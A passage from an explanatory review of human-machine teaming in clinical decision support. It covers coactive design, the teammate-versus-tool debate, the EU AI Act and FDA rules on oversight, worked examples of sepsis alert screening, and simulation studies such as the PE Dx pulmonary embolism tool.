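Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, shorten the list to three properties and add a method for applying them. The paper, whose authors include two of the authors of the ten challenges, deals with robots, but the definitions carry over to software:

- Observability means that each party can see what it needs to know about the other's state, the task and the surroundings.
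- Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
- Directability means that each party can influence what the other does, by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

All three apply to both the human and the machine. A designer should aim for enough of each, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

How much is enough depends on where the parties rely on each other. Johnson and colleagues distinguish "hard" dependence, where one party can't do the job without the other, from "soft" dependence, where help only makes the work faster or more reliable. They suspect that great teams differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependence. Help can also create new needs. A hospital that installs a risk score needs a way for nurses to correct it, just as a blind person who gets a guide dog needs a way to tell the dog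 where to go.

To find these relationships, the designer breaks the task into steps and lists what each step requires. For each party that could perform a step, the designer records whether it can do so reliably, unreliably, only partly or not at all. The designer also records whether the other party's help would be essential, improve reliability, save effort or add nothing. The designer then works out who has to see, predict or change what in the arrangements worth supporting.

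### A worked table: a nurse and a tool

The table below applies a simplified version of this method to an invented case. A nurse in an emergency department decides the order in which waiting patients see a doctor, and software suggests an order based on their records.

| Step | Who can do it | Who can support it | What each must see or be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take pulse, temperature and blood pressure | Nurse, reliably; tool, not at all | Tool flags missing or implausible readings | The tool receives each reading and its time; the nurse sees the flag and can correct the reading |
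| Judge how ill the patient looks | Nurse, fairly reliably; tool, not at all | No one | The nurse can record the judgment in a form that the tool uses |
| Estimate the risk of getting worse | Either, unreliably | Each for the other: the tool draws on many past cases, the nurse on what the record omits | The nurse sees the score, the readings behind it and their age, and can have it recalculated |
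| Put patients in order | Either, unreliably | Tool proposes an order; nurse checks it | The nurse sees a change before it takes effect and can reject it; the tool keeps her order until she agrees to another |
| Recheck patients who are waiting | Nurse, but not everyone at once; tool, not at all | Tool tracks who is overdue | The nurse knows when reminders will come and can postpone one; the tool receives the new readings |

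The fourth row shows how the method produces a specific requirement. If the software automatically reorders the list whenever a score changes, the nurse may come back from a patient to find that someone she had moved up has moved down again. She can't predict the order of the list or keep her changes in place. Previewing each change solves both problems but takes time, which matters if scores change every few minutes. The designer might therefore limit previews to changes that move a patient by several places.

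The table lists the possible arrangements but doesn't show which one leads to the best decisions. It also doesn't specify whether the nurse should estimate the risk before she sees the score, as she would have to if the hospital wanted to measure reliance on it.

### The evidence for coactive design

Johnson and colleagues support coactive design with a result from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified to operate a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose and drive a car. Their own institute used the method and came first with 52 points out of 60, while the next team scored 39.

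The hose task shows what the method contributed. The team first tried to automate the grasp completely by replaying a recorded sequence of movements. This kept failing because the robot couldn't detect whether it was holding the hose and the operator had no chance to check. The team then let the operator step through the sequence and preview each movement, but any failure still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a movement. The team used 50 such sequences over five runs. Half ran without intervention, and the operator recovered from all eight failures.

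The contest is weak evidence that coactive design caused the win. Teams also differed in their software, operators and resources, and no one ran the same robot with and without the method. The hose task is more informative because one team changed one part of its design and saw the result, though the team reports this as an account of development, not a controlled test. The contest also scored physical tasks, where failure is easier to see than in a decision.

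### Is the machine a teammate?

Much of this literature calls the machine a teammate, and the word has caused more argument than the methods have. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues look forward to machines that work less like tools and more like teammates. Johnson and Vera (2019) call the lack of "teaming intelligence" one of the most prominent gaps in intelligent systems, and say that it can affect a system's performance, resilience and even viability. For these researchers, the word is useful in practice. A designer who thinks of a sepsis model as a tool may stop once it predicts well, without asking how it hands over a case, as they would if they thought of it as a teammate.

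The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the idea of the computer as a teammate. In an extract from his book, published as *Hitting the Books*, he argues that computers are very different from human partners and are not legally or morally responsible participants. He also asks whether the idea will leave users misled and disappointed. He prefers the name "tele-bots", which is meant to suggest devices under human control. In *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) applies the same concern to decisions about mortgages, jobs and parole, and says that putting machine autonomy first makes hidden biases more dangerous. He wants people to steer AI rather than accept the control of algorithms they can neither see nor direct.

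The point about responsibility is strongest where a decision can badly harm someone. If a screener closes a report because the score was low and the child is later hurt, the family needs to know who made the decision. "The team decided" is a poor answer because the tool, unlike the screener, can't be questioned, disciplined or sued.

Defenders of the word "teammate" reply that a teammate doesn't have to resemble a person. Their favourite example, mentioned in a discussion in the *Human-AI-Robot Teaming Technical Group* of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, is the search-and-rescue dog. Its handler works with it as a partner, but nobody thinks the dog is responsible for the search. The example shows that people can work with a partner without holding it responsible, but not that they will do the same with software that writes fluent advice and can sound more certain than the clinician.

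Researchers could test whether the word "teammate" misleads people by giving two groups of clinicians the same tool, calling it a teammate for only one group, and comparing how often each group follows wrong advice. If the word does mislead people, dropping it from manuals might not solve the problem, since some clinicians have described an alert as a partner.

Several authors keep the idea of collaboration but put the person in charge. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, shares the worry that people could lose control through teaming, and insists that they keep the leading role and make the final decision. An article in Communications of the ACM defends the term "co-pilot", arguing that the pilot makes the critical decisions and can withdraw the co-pilot's duties. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and propose the term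 "sidekick".

### Do the two camps recommend different designs?

The two camps agree on most features of the nurse's tool. According to The Next Web (2022), Shneiderman's guidelines call for previews of expected actions, audit trails, and reviews of failures and near misses. Previews make software more predictable, and the winning robotics team built one, a virtual arm that turned red if the real arm couldn't reach the position the operator wanted. Shneiderman's demand for human control also covers much of what Johnson and colleagues mean by directability. Both camps would let the nurse see a new order before it takes effect and reject it.

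The audit trail and the failure review matter more to Shneiderman's camp. An audit trail lets someone else reconstruct a decision months later, whereas observability concerns what people can see while they work. None of the ten challenges includes an audit trail, so a hospital could meet every requirement in the table above and still be unable to explain why a patient waited four hours.

The larger disagreement is over how much the machine should do on its own initiative. Klein and colleagues want machines that can detect when a person is in trouble and adjust, and in coactive design the person and the machine can each direct the other. Suppose the nurse has twelve patients and hasn't opened the last three reminders. Software built as a teammate might infer that she is overloaded, hold back the less urgent reminders and send one to a colleague, while software built as a controllable tool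 would do this only under a rule that she or the ward had set. The teammate version could help on a night when no one has time to change the settings, but its inference could be wrong, and she might not know which reminders it had held back.

Neither label settles that choice, but a hospital could test it by running the same risk model in both versions and comparing how long the sickest patients waited and how often nurses missed a reminder they needed.

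## Turning the principles into requirements for a tool

A requirement is a checkable statement about a tool or the work around it. For example, the principle "keep the nurse informed" could become the requirement "show the time of the last blood test beside the score". To turn principles into requirements, designers must make a series of decisions about the work, the alert and the people who answer it. They need to make these decisions roughly in order, because each one limits the next.

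### Study the decision as people make it now

The first step is to find out how people make the decision without the tool. Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, describe a method they developed in a European project on electricity, railways and air traffic control. They recommend watching and interviewing experienced workers, because people often do a task differently from the written procedure. For each part of the task, the designer records its purpose, who does it and with whom, what that person needs to know, and how they learned it. On a hospital ward, the designer might learn that nurses call a doctor about patients who "look wrong" well before any reading is abnormal.

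The designer then follows a case from person to person. For a sepsis alert, that means finding out who takes the readings, when they reach the computer, who can order a blood test, and who takes over when the shift changes. Each handover takes time. At one of Wong and colleagues' sites, the sepsis model's median lead was only 1.4 hours, so a half-hour wait for a doctor would use up more than a third of it.

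Aviation has a similar guide for people without specialist training. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from an EU-funded project, sets out three phases: breaking the existing task into goals and steps, dividing the work between the person and the software, and looking for risks in the proposed design. The project aims for 80% of the benefit of a full analysis at 20% of the cost. It also warns that the method will not ensure safety on its own, because it deals mainly with people and much less with technology or organisation. A hospital using only this method could design a clear alert without noticing that no one on the night shift is available to answer it.

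### How MITRE turns research into requirements

McDermott, Walker and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, rewrote research findings on people and automation as requirements that teams buying military systems could use. They explain in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* that the research was not systematically reaching those teams.

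The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) sorts the research into ten themes, including observability, predictability and directability, and gives general requirements for each. Most of the requirements cite the studies behind them. They are deliberately worded broadly enough to cover anything from a vehicle to a planning assistant, so each project has to adapt them.

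Adapting it takes three steps. First, the designers interview at least three to five people in each role, for about 90 minutes each, and ask about real incidents, such as a time when someone was confused about what the system was doing. They then label each useful remark with its themes. Finally, they either use the interviews to make a general requirement specific or start from the remarks and write requirements that address them.

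McDermott and colleagues take the general requirement that an operator can redirect the automation's tasks and turn it into two specific requirements for a telescope that runs itself: the operator can change its pattern for scanning the sky, and can intervene if it starts to close its dome. In interviews about an army planning tool, a member of staff similarly wanted to be able to override the tool's analysis of routes, because a dry creek bed that looks passable on the map may be impassable after three days of rain.

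The table applies the method to a hospital alert. The remarks and the specific requirements are invented.

| General requirement in the guide | What staff might say | Requirement for the alert |
|---|---|---|
| The system "shall provide details about when information was last updated" | "I can't tell if it has seen the latest blood test" | The alert shows the time of every reading behind the score |
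| The operator can override the automation | "His pulse is high because he's just been walking" | A doctor can silence the alert for four hours, unless another reading gets worse |
| The automation "shall minimize false alarms" | "There are so many that I stop reading them" | Doctors receive at most 35 alerts per 1,000 patients, and at least 40% are true |
| The automation interrupts people only when appropriate | "It goes off while I'm measuring out drugs" | Reminders that can wait appear after the nurse closes the medication screen |

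The third row shows how much the guide leaves the designer to decide. A hospital could minimise false alarms by switching the alert off, so the requirement is of little use until someone decides how many missed cases are acceptable.

McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the general requirements can contradict one another, since no single system is meant to meet them all. One requirement is that the human operator must not be removed from command, while another is that designers should consider giving the automation final authority over some time-critical decisions. A hospital can't resolve that conflict from the guide alone. McDermott and colleagues also translate earlier research into requirements without testing it, and they do not compare tools built with the guide to tools built without it.

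### Divide the work so that the person's part is possible

Once the designers know the task, they can allocate functions. The interdependence table in the previous section is one way to list the options. To choose between them, Zinsli and colleagues ask whether the person still uses the knowledge the job requires and can still acquire it. They rate each part of the job low, medium or high on each question.

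Their fictitious example is a heating company that wants AI to help it prepare quotations. If the AI analyses the building data and works out what the heating system must do, the engineers may no longer understand the project well enough to tell whether the proposed system suits it. The final design therefore leaves that work to the engineers. They also propose the systems themselves, and the AI lists evidence for and against each one, so they keep using what they know.

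A hospital could make a similar choice between an alert that tells the nurse a patient probably has sepsis and a tool that shows her the evidence for and against it only after she suspects sepsis herself. The second design would do more to preserve her skill, but it would not help with patients she never suspected of having sepsis. A hospital that mainly wants to catch overlooked cases would therefore need the alert, and would have to preserve her skill in another way, such as regular practice without it.

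Zinsli and colleagues put screen design last because even a good screen cannot make up for a role that nobody could perform. Examining every alert alone on a busy night may be such a role for a doctor.

### Set the threshold and choose who sees the alert

The right threshold depends on who will check the alerts, as the joint optimisation example showed. Another hypothetical example shows what a hospital gains and loses if a nurse screens alerts before doctors see them. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have a dangerous condition. The tool flags 16 of them and falsely flags 98 of the other 980, so 14% of its 114 alerts are correct.

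The hospital could send all 114 alerts to doctors. It could also have a nurse look at each flagged patient first and pass on the alerts that seem real, as some hospitals do. If she passes on 90% of the true alerts and 20% of the false ones, the doctors receive 34 alerts on average, of which 14.4 (42%) are true and 19.6 are false. Or the hospital could have no nurse and raise the threshold, which in this example catches 12 cases and falsely flags 30 patients.

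| Arrangement | Alerts that reach doctors | True alerts among them | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert goes to a doctor | 114 | 16 | 14% |
| A nurse screens the alerts | 34 | 14.4 | 42% |
| Higher threshold, no nurse | 42 | 12 | 29% |

Screening spares the doctors 80 alerts and makes each remaining one about three times as likely to be true. It also removes 1.6 true cases on average, in addition to the four that the tool missed. The nurse can't catch those four by screening, because she sees only flagged patients.

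Having a nurse screen the alerts first also takes time. If a nurse needs four minutes for each alert and a doctor needs ten, screening takes 7.6 hours of nursing time and saves 13.3 hours of doctors' time. However, every true case now waits for the nurse before it reaches a doctor. That delay may be acceptable for a condition that develops over a day, but not for one that develops within an hour.

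Whether screening finds more cases depends on what doctors do with the alerts they receive. If they properly follow up 80% of the true alerts when they receive all 114, they find 12.8 cases. With screening, they would have to follow up at least 89% of the true alerts to match that. This seems plausible if their carelessness comes from false alerts, but the hospital would have to measure it. If they follow up every alert both with and without screening, screening loses 1.6 cases.

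The nurse does better than the higher threshold in this example because she has information the tool lacks, such as how the patient looks. This advantage depends on her staying attentive, and she now handles the 98 false alerts that used to tire the doctors. If she passed on 70% of true alerts instead of 90%, the doctors would receive 11.2 true cases, fewer than with the higher threshold and no nurse. The hospital therefore needs to limit how many alerts she handles in a shift. The calculation also counts one alert per patient, but a score that updates every few minutes can raise several.

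Designers also have to choose when the advice appears. An alert can interrupt, wait until someone opens the patient's record, or appear only after the clinician has written down a first judgment. An alert that interrupts is the most likely to be seen, but it also takes the most attention, so it makes sense to interrupt only for the most serious warnings, as Penda Health, a group of clinics in Kenya, did with its note-checker.

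### Provide for override, escalation and training

Overriding the advice should take no more effort than accepting it. If a doctor can accept an alert with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, the design encourages over-reliance. Asking the doctor to choose from a short list of reasons is a reasonable compromise, because the hospital can learn from the answers. The override also has to take effect, so that the same alert doesn't come back ten minutes later.

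Escalation covers alerts that nobody responds to. The hospital might require that an unanswered alert go to the nurse in charge after 15 minutes and to the emergency team after 30. It should also specify what the screening nurse does when she is unsure and who can switch off the whole alert system. Herrmann saw a danger in stopping a whole system, so the hospital also needs a way to tell everyone who depends on the alerts to go back to checking patients without them.

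Training should include cases in which the tool is wrong. McDermott and colleagues give the example of a targeting system whose users are told that it is 99% accurate over land but misses 22% of targets over water. An overall accuracy figure would not show them when to be careful. For a sepsis score, the equivalent warning would be about new arrivals with no blood count. McDermott and colleagues advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust rather than greater trust", so a training course that only made staff more confident in the tool would have failed.

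### Monitor the results and revise the design

McDermott and colleagues tell designers to treat a design as a hypothesis about how people and technology will work together, and to keep or reject it on the evidence. This resembles Cherns's principle of incompletion, but also requires the hospital to decide in advance which results would count against the design. In the example, the hospital might review the arrangement if fewer than 30% of the alerts that reach doctors are true, or if the nurse passes on fewer than 85% of the true ones.

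The second figure is hard to measure. The nurse dismisses about 80 alerts for every 1,000 patients, and only about 2% of those are true. A manager who checked 20 dismissed alerts at random would find no missed cases about two times in three, even though the nurse had missed some. The hospital would do better to start from patients later diagnosed with the condition and trace what happened to each. This would also reveal the cases the tool never flagged.

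Asking users is quicker and reveals different problems. McDermott and colleagues tried a questionnaire on users of a prototype for controlling unmanned vehicles. Answers became shorter and less useful as users worked through it, so McDermott and colleagues recommend an interview instead. The answers did show that the prototype sometimes started a plan by itself, and the operator then had to investigate why. Such answers can show where a tool is confusing but not whether decisions improved. In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a 2021 briefing for US defence evaluators, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues noted that the human-machine teams then in development had never gone through formal testing.

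Revising a tool can mean changing how people work with it as well as changing the model. If doctors start ignoring alerts, a hospital could get a faster result by changing who receives them than by asking the supplier for a more accurate model.

### What European and American rules require

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes some of these design choices legal requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a particular concern under the article when a system gives recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Article 26 requires organisations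 that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products already regulated by other EU safety laws, which are listed in Annex I. According to Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*, Annex III uses include law enforcement and credit scoring, and Annex I products include medical devices. The August 2028 date would therefore apply to a sepsis alert that counts as a high-risk medical device.

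American rules approach the matter differently, by asking whether the software is a medical device at all. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such devices. Under a law of 2016, decision-support software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
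2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The fourth criterion is close to a legal version of observability. FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language what information the software uses, how it works and how they tested it, and by making the output show when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. FDA also warns against overloading the reader.

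FDA also considers how much time the professional has. It expects automation bias to increase when a decision is urgent, because the user can't properly consider other information. It therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion. One of its examples of a regulated device is software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and raise an alarm. A notice that a drug conflicts with a patient's allergy can fall outside regulation, provided the clinician can review the basis for it.

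FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support software is more permissive than the 2022 version. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics had accused FDA of adding conditions to the 2022 version that weren't in the law and of holding back innovation. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that, under the 2022 version, software that gave a risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion.

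FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one recommendation makes clinical sense and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems, but a tool that predicts them within the next 24 hours remains regulated. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA doesn't say how soon the predicted problems must be for a tool to be regulated. They also question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score that nobody has properly validated can harm patients. FDA issued the changes without asking for public comment. The guidance describes the agency's current thinking and isn't binding.

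### Do duties on paper secure real oversight?

Both sets of rules mention automation bias, but neither guarantees doctors more time to check alerts. If each of the 114 alerts takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes 19 hours of doctors' time for every 1,000 patients. If the hospital provided only five of those hours, most alerts would go without a proper check, even if the supplier had built a clear explanation and a working override and the hospital had trained its doctors and named one of them as the overseer. Article 26 comes closest to addressing this, because "support" could reasonably include enough time and staff, but it sets no minimum.

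The fourth criterion of the American test has a similar gap. It concerns what the developer intends the software to let a professional do, but whether the professional has time to do it depends on the hospital. FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but a test in a quiet room would not show whether they do so at the end of a night shift.

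Zinsli and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, similar to Bainbridge's point that operators can't properly check a computer that decides better than they do. They add that checking gets harder as the AI improves, because its remaining errors are harder to spot. On this view, it is unfair to make people responsible for catching those errors, and more training won't help.

The objection applies to some tools more than others. A nurse can check a sepsis alert against the patient in front of her without understanding the model. A hotline screener who sees only a score and a brief report has much less to check the score against. A clinician who reads a fluent but mistaken note from a language model may have the patient's record available and see no reason to open it. Oversight is most realistic where the person has independent evidence and a reason to look at it.

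The duties could still be useful. A ward manager who needs another nurse can point to a legal obligation to support oversight, and a supplier that must provide an override can't sell it as an optional extra. But an inspector who only confirms that the override exists learns little about whether anyone uses it well. The inspector would learn more by asking how many minutes staff have for each alert, and how often they catch wrong recommendations deliberately inserted into a practice session.

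## Simulation studies that compare a redesigned tool with an ordinary one

Most studies of decision-support tools compare people who have a tool with people who don't, so they can't show whether a better design would have helped more. A few simulation studies come closer to testing the design guidance. The researchers invent patient cases, have the same clinicians make the same kind of decision with two tools that differ in design, and compare the results. Because the researchers wrote the cases, they know which decision is right.

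The tools in these studies follow fixed rules, such as adding points to a risk score if the patient's pulse is fast. Unlike the sepsis model, none of them uses machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data. A doctor can check the score by adding up the points, and it is wrong only if someone entered wrong data or the rule doesn't suit the patient. These studies can therefore show whether a design makes good advice easier to use, but they reveal little about whether it helps people notice bad advice.

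### Two tools for diagnosing a clot in the lung

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It can kill, but its symptoms have many other causes. A CT scan can find the clot but exposes the patient to radiation, so guidelines ask doctors to rule out a clot without a scan where they can. They do this with two checklists, the Wells score and the PERC rule. The emergency department in the main study used them as follows:

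- If the Wells score is above 6, the doctor orders a scan.
- If it is between 2 and 6, the doctor orders a D-dimer, a blood test that makes a clot very unlikely if the result is normal.
- If it is below 2, the doctor goes through the PERC rule, and orders a D-dimer if any of its criteria is positive. If none is, the doctor orders nothing.

Many physicians work out these scores on a public website called MDCalc. In *Health IT-Supported Process for Preventing and Managing Venous Thromboembolism (VTE)*, Carayon, Brown and colleagues describe how they designed PE Dx, an alternative built into a Wisconsin hospital's electronic records. They interviewed emergency staff at three hospitals and found that physicians had to look in nine places in the record for the relevant information, and could do so in up to 26 orders. Six specialists in human factors (the study of how to fit tools and work to people)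 and two clinicians then worked on the design over nine sessions.

The table compares the two tools on the main principles that the team applied.

| Principle | PE Dx | Web calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Automate the gathering of information | Fills in some criteria from the patient's record | The physician looks up the data and enters them |
| Automate the analysis | Adds up the Wells score | Adds up the Wells score |
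| Support the choice of action | Recommends no test, a D-dimer or a scan | The physician decides how to combine the two checklists |
| Keep the physician in control | The physician can correct a value such as the heart rate | The physician enters every value |
| Reduce workload | Reuses Wells answers in the PERC rule, which appears only when needed | The physician fills in each checklist separately |
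| Prevent errors | Requires an answer to all seven Wells criteria | Gives a score even if some answers are missing |

Several of these principles match ideas from human-machine teaming. Correcting the heart rate is a simple form of directability, and PE Dx supports observability by showing how many points each criterion adds. Both tools add up the score, so the second row can't explain any difference in results.

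### What the 32 physicians did

Eight senior emergency physicians and 24 doctors in training worked through five cases with the web calculator and, about a week later, five similar cases with PE Dx. For each case they read the patient's notes, completed the tool and chose between no test, a D-dimer and a scan. *Application of human factors to improve usability of clinical decision support*, the journal article on the experiment, defines an appropriate decision as one that matched the guideline.

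| Average per case | Web calculator | PE Dx |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate decisions | 84% | 94% |
| Time | 117 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Workload, as physicians rated it from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Windows and other screen elements used | 15.5 | 10.2 |
| Clicks | 16.5 | 17.9 |
| Confidence in the decision, from 0 to 100 | 80 | 83 |

Every difference except the one in confidence was statistically significant. Physicians made 160 decisions with each tool, of which 26 were inappropriate with the ordinary tool and 9 with PE Dx. PE Dx took more clicks because it requires an answer to every Wells criterion, but the physicians found the work lighter. Click count alone would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing between the tools.

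The experiment can't show which principle made the difference, because the team applied several at once. Guiding physicians through the steps may have helped, since they went through the checklists in the recommended order in 98% of cases with PE Dx and only 51% with the calculator. But the order can't matter in every case. With the calculator, physicians departed from it in 49% of cases and made an inappropriate decision in only 16%, so in at least 33% they went out of order and still decided appropriately.

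Practice could also explain some of the 21 seconds saved, although the researchers think it unlikely that it affected the results. Every physician used the calculator first, so they had already worked through five very similar cases before they saw PE Dx. The researchers had also designed PE Dx themselves, and both they and the physicians knew which tool was new.

### What happens when the advice can be wrong

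The researchers wrote the cases so that the rules always led to the appropriate decision. A physician who entered the data correctly and always followed PE Dx would therefore have scored 100%. Complementarity was impossible because a physician using the tool could not outperform the tool alone.

Eight of the nine inappropriate decisions with PE Dx went against its recommendation, and in seven of those the physician skipped a D-dimer test that the tool had recommended. All eight are cases of under-reliance, though the researchers didn't ask the physicians for their reasons. In the ninth case, the only one that bears on over-reliance, a physician entered the wrong data and got the wrong recommendation.

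With a less reliable tool, the same design could have mixed effects. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 800 are right, and a redesign raises the share that doctors follow from 84% to 94%, whether the advice is right or wrong. Doctors would reject 48 right recommendations instead of 128, but they would follow 188 wrong ones instead of 168. They would make 60 fewer errors overall. The redesign would still do more harm than good if following wrong advice were more than four times as harmful as rejecting right advice. (These numbers are invented.)

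PE Dx recommends an action, the step at which Onnasch and colleagues found the sharpest trade-off between good routine performance and poor performance after a failure. Some of its safeguards would also be hard to copy in a machine-learning tool. A screen can show the points for seven criteria, but a machine-learning model may combine hundreds of measurements in ways that don't reduce to points.

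### Redesigned alerts and reminders

In a 2014 simulation, Russ and colleagues had 20 prescribers from the US Department of Veterans Affairs use both the department's existing prescription alerts and a redesigned set, which warned about allergies, drug interactions, and drugs that were unsafe for a patient's condition. Prescribers made a median of two prescribing errors with the redesigned alerts and four with the originals. They also dealt with the redesigned alerts faster, even though they had not been trained on them.

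Unlike Carayon and colleagues, Russ and colleagues varied which design people used first, so practice is much less likely to explain their results. They thought three changes had probably helped: removing screen features that led to mistakes, putting the patient's relevant data next to the decision, and presenting the warning as a table instead of running text. This is plausible, but they tested the changes only together, so a hospital that adopted just the table might get little of the benefit.

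In *Redesign of a computerized clinical reminder for colorectal cancer screening*, 12 primary care clinicians compared the Veterans Health Administration's existing reminder with a prototype designed to address barriers that researchers had seen in clinics. The prototype improved some aspects of usability and workflow fit, but did not reduce the clinicians' workload. The measurements came from questionnaires, so they don't show whether the clinicians would have screened patients more appropriately.

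Ratings of how well a tool fits the workflow are also hard to interpret when the workflow is simulated. The clinicians had no patients waiting, and no colleagues interrupted them with questions about other patients.

### PE Dx in a working emergency department

The Wisconsin hospital installed PE Dx in its emergency department in December 2018. Salwei, Hoonakker and colleagues (2022) surveyed the physicians there for *Usability of a human factors-based clinical decision support in the emergency department*, and 47 (56%) replied. They rated the tool highly usable, as the physicians in the simulation had, but seldom used it.

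These two findings are compatible because a usability questionnaire measures what a tool is like to use, not whether anyone will remember to open it. In the simulation, a researcher told the physicians to complete PE Dx for every patient. In the department, physicians had to remember that it existed, find it in the record and decide that it was worth the time. In the simulation, 28 of the 32 physicians said they preferred PE Dx to the calculator, but even this clear preference was a poor guide to later use.

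Low use also limits how much the tool can improve decisions. If physicians opened PE Dx for one in five suspected clots, and the full ten-point gain from the simulation held in practice, the share of appropriate decisions across the department would rise by two points. The survey didn't measure whether decisions improved.

The physicians named several barriers, above all that the tool didn't fit their workflow. For example, a physician who decides to order a scan while talking to a colleague at the bedside has little reason to open PE Dx afterwards, even if the form is faster to fill in.

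In *Post-implementation usability evaluation of a human factors-based clinical decision support*, Salwei, Hoonakker and colleagues (2023) drew 294 remarks about what helped or hindered use of the tool from interviews with 12 of the department's physicians. About two-thirds of the remarks concerned principles that the designers had applied. The rest fell into 18 other categories, which the researchers treat as gaps in the design process. Several of the barriers came from the physical environment, the organisation and the way physicians worked with others. The counts include both praise and complaints, so they don't show which barrier most hindered use of the tool.

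PE Dx was a better test of screen design than of sociotechnical design as a whole, because the principles that Carayon and colleagues list for it all concern the data, the screen or the recommendation. None covers who should open the tool or when in a patient's visit they should do so.

The same project had produced a broader list for preventing clots in patients already in hospital. That list includes clear roles, a structure for shift handovers, enough space for the team, and no added workload. Carayon and colleagues had good reason to include roles, because 48% of senior physicians and 59% of doctors in training named their own group when asked who was best placed to check each day whether a patient needed preventive treatment. The team did not build or test a tool from this list, so no one knows whether following it would have increased use.

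### A similar tool in two Canadian hospitals

*Deployment of a human centred clinical decision support system for pulmonary embolism* (Altabbaa and colleagues, 2024) studied how doctors diagnosed real patients on the wards of two Canadian hospitals. It compared six months with a new tool for diagnosing pulmonary embolism to six months before the tool was introduced. Physicians who didn't know which period a case came from scored how well each diagnosis had followed the evidence-based recommendations, from 0 to 1.

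The overall score was 0.63 with the tool and 0.60 before it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But fewer cases had very low scores, and doctors ordered fewer tests. The share of patients who had a CT scan fell from 75% to 62%, and the share who had a D-dimer test fell from 56% to 43%.

Scans fell by about 13 for every 100 patients investigated for a clot, a large reduction that spared those patients radiation. The study measured adherence and testing but not missed clots, so it does not show whether the reduction was safe. The tool may also not have caused the whole reduction, because doctors would have ordered fewer tests anyway if the patients in the second period happened to be at lower risk.

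Doctors who used the Wells score followed the recommendations more closely (median adherence 0.76) than those who didn't (0.59). Getting everyone to use the score might not raise adherence by that much, because careful doctors may be more likely to use it, and calculating the score may itself be one of the recommended steps.

The Canadian results can't confirm or contradict the Wisconsin simulation, because Carayon and colleagues compared a redesigned tool with an ordinary one, while Altabbaa and colleagues compared a human-centred tool with the hospitals' earlier practice. If the Canadian tool did reduce scans, an ordinary calculator in the same record system might have done so too. A hospital could test this by giving some wards the redesigned tool and others a plain version with the same rules, and counting both the scans and the clots that doctors missed.

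## Experiments on when and how advice is shown

Language models and image classifiers make mistakes that their users didn't cause, so experiments with them can test how people handle wrong advice, which the PE Dx simulation couldn't do. Researchers can also change one feature of the advice, such as when it appears, and keep the rest the same.

### From an ordinary chatbot to a structured one

In 2024 Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested whether access to an ordinary large language model chatbot improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning on written cases. Physicians with the model did not score significantly better than physicians with conventional resources, whose median score was 74%. The model alone scored 92%. One proposed explanation was that the physicians had too little practice writing chatbot prompts.

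Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), treated that result as a design problem. Without retraining GPT-4, they wrote instructions that made it work through each case in stages. The clinician and the model each assess the case. The model then writes a synthesis that lists the possible diagnoses, shows whether the clinician, the model or both proposed each one, and comments on the evidence for and against it. The clinician can then question the model about any of this.

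Seventy clinicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two workflows:

- **AI first (27 clinicians).** The clinician pasted the case into the system, read the model's analysis and then answered. The synthesis was optional.
- **AI second (43 clinicians).** The clinician answered with the help of conventional resources such as Google, and then pasted both the case and the answers into the system. After reading the model's analysis and the synthesis, the clinician kept or revised the answers.

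Physicians who didn't know where the answers came from marked them out of 19. The final diagnosis and the next steps were together worth four points, and the other 15 were for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them. A score of 85% therefore doesn't mean clinicians diagnosed 85% of the patients correctly.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
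| Clinicians, AI second | 82% |
| Clinicians, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

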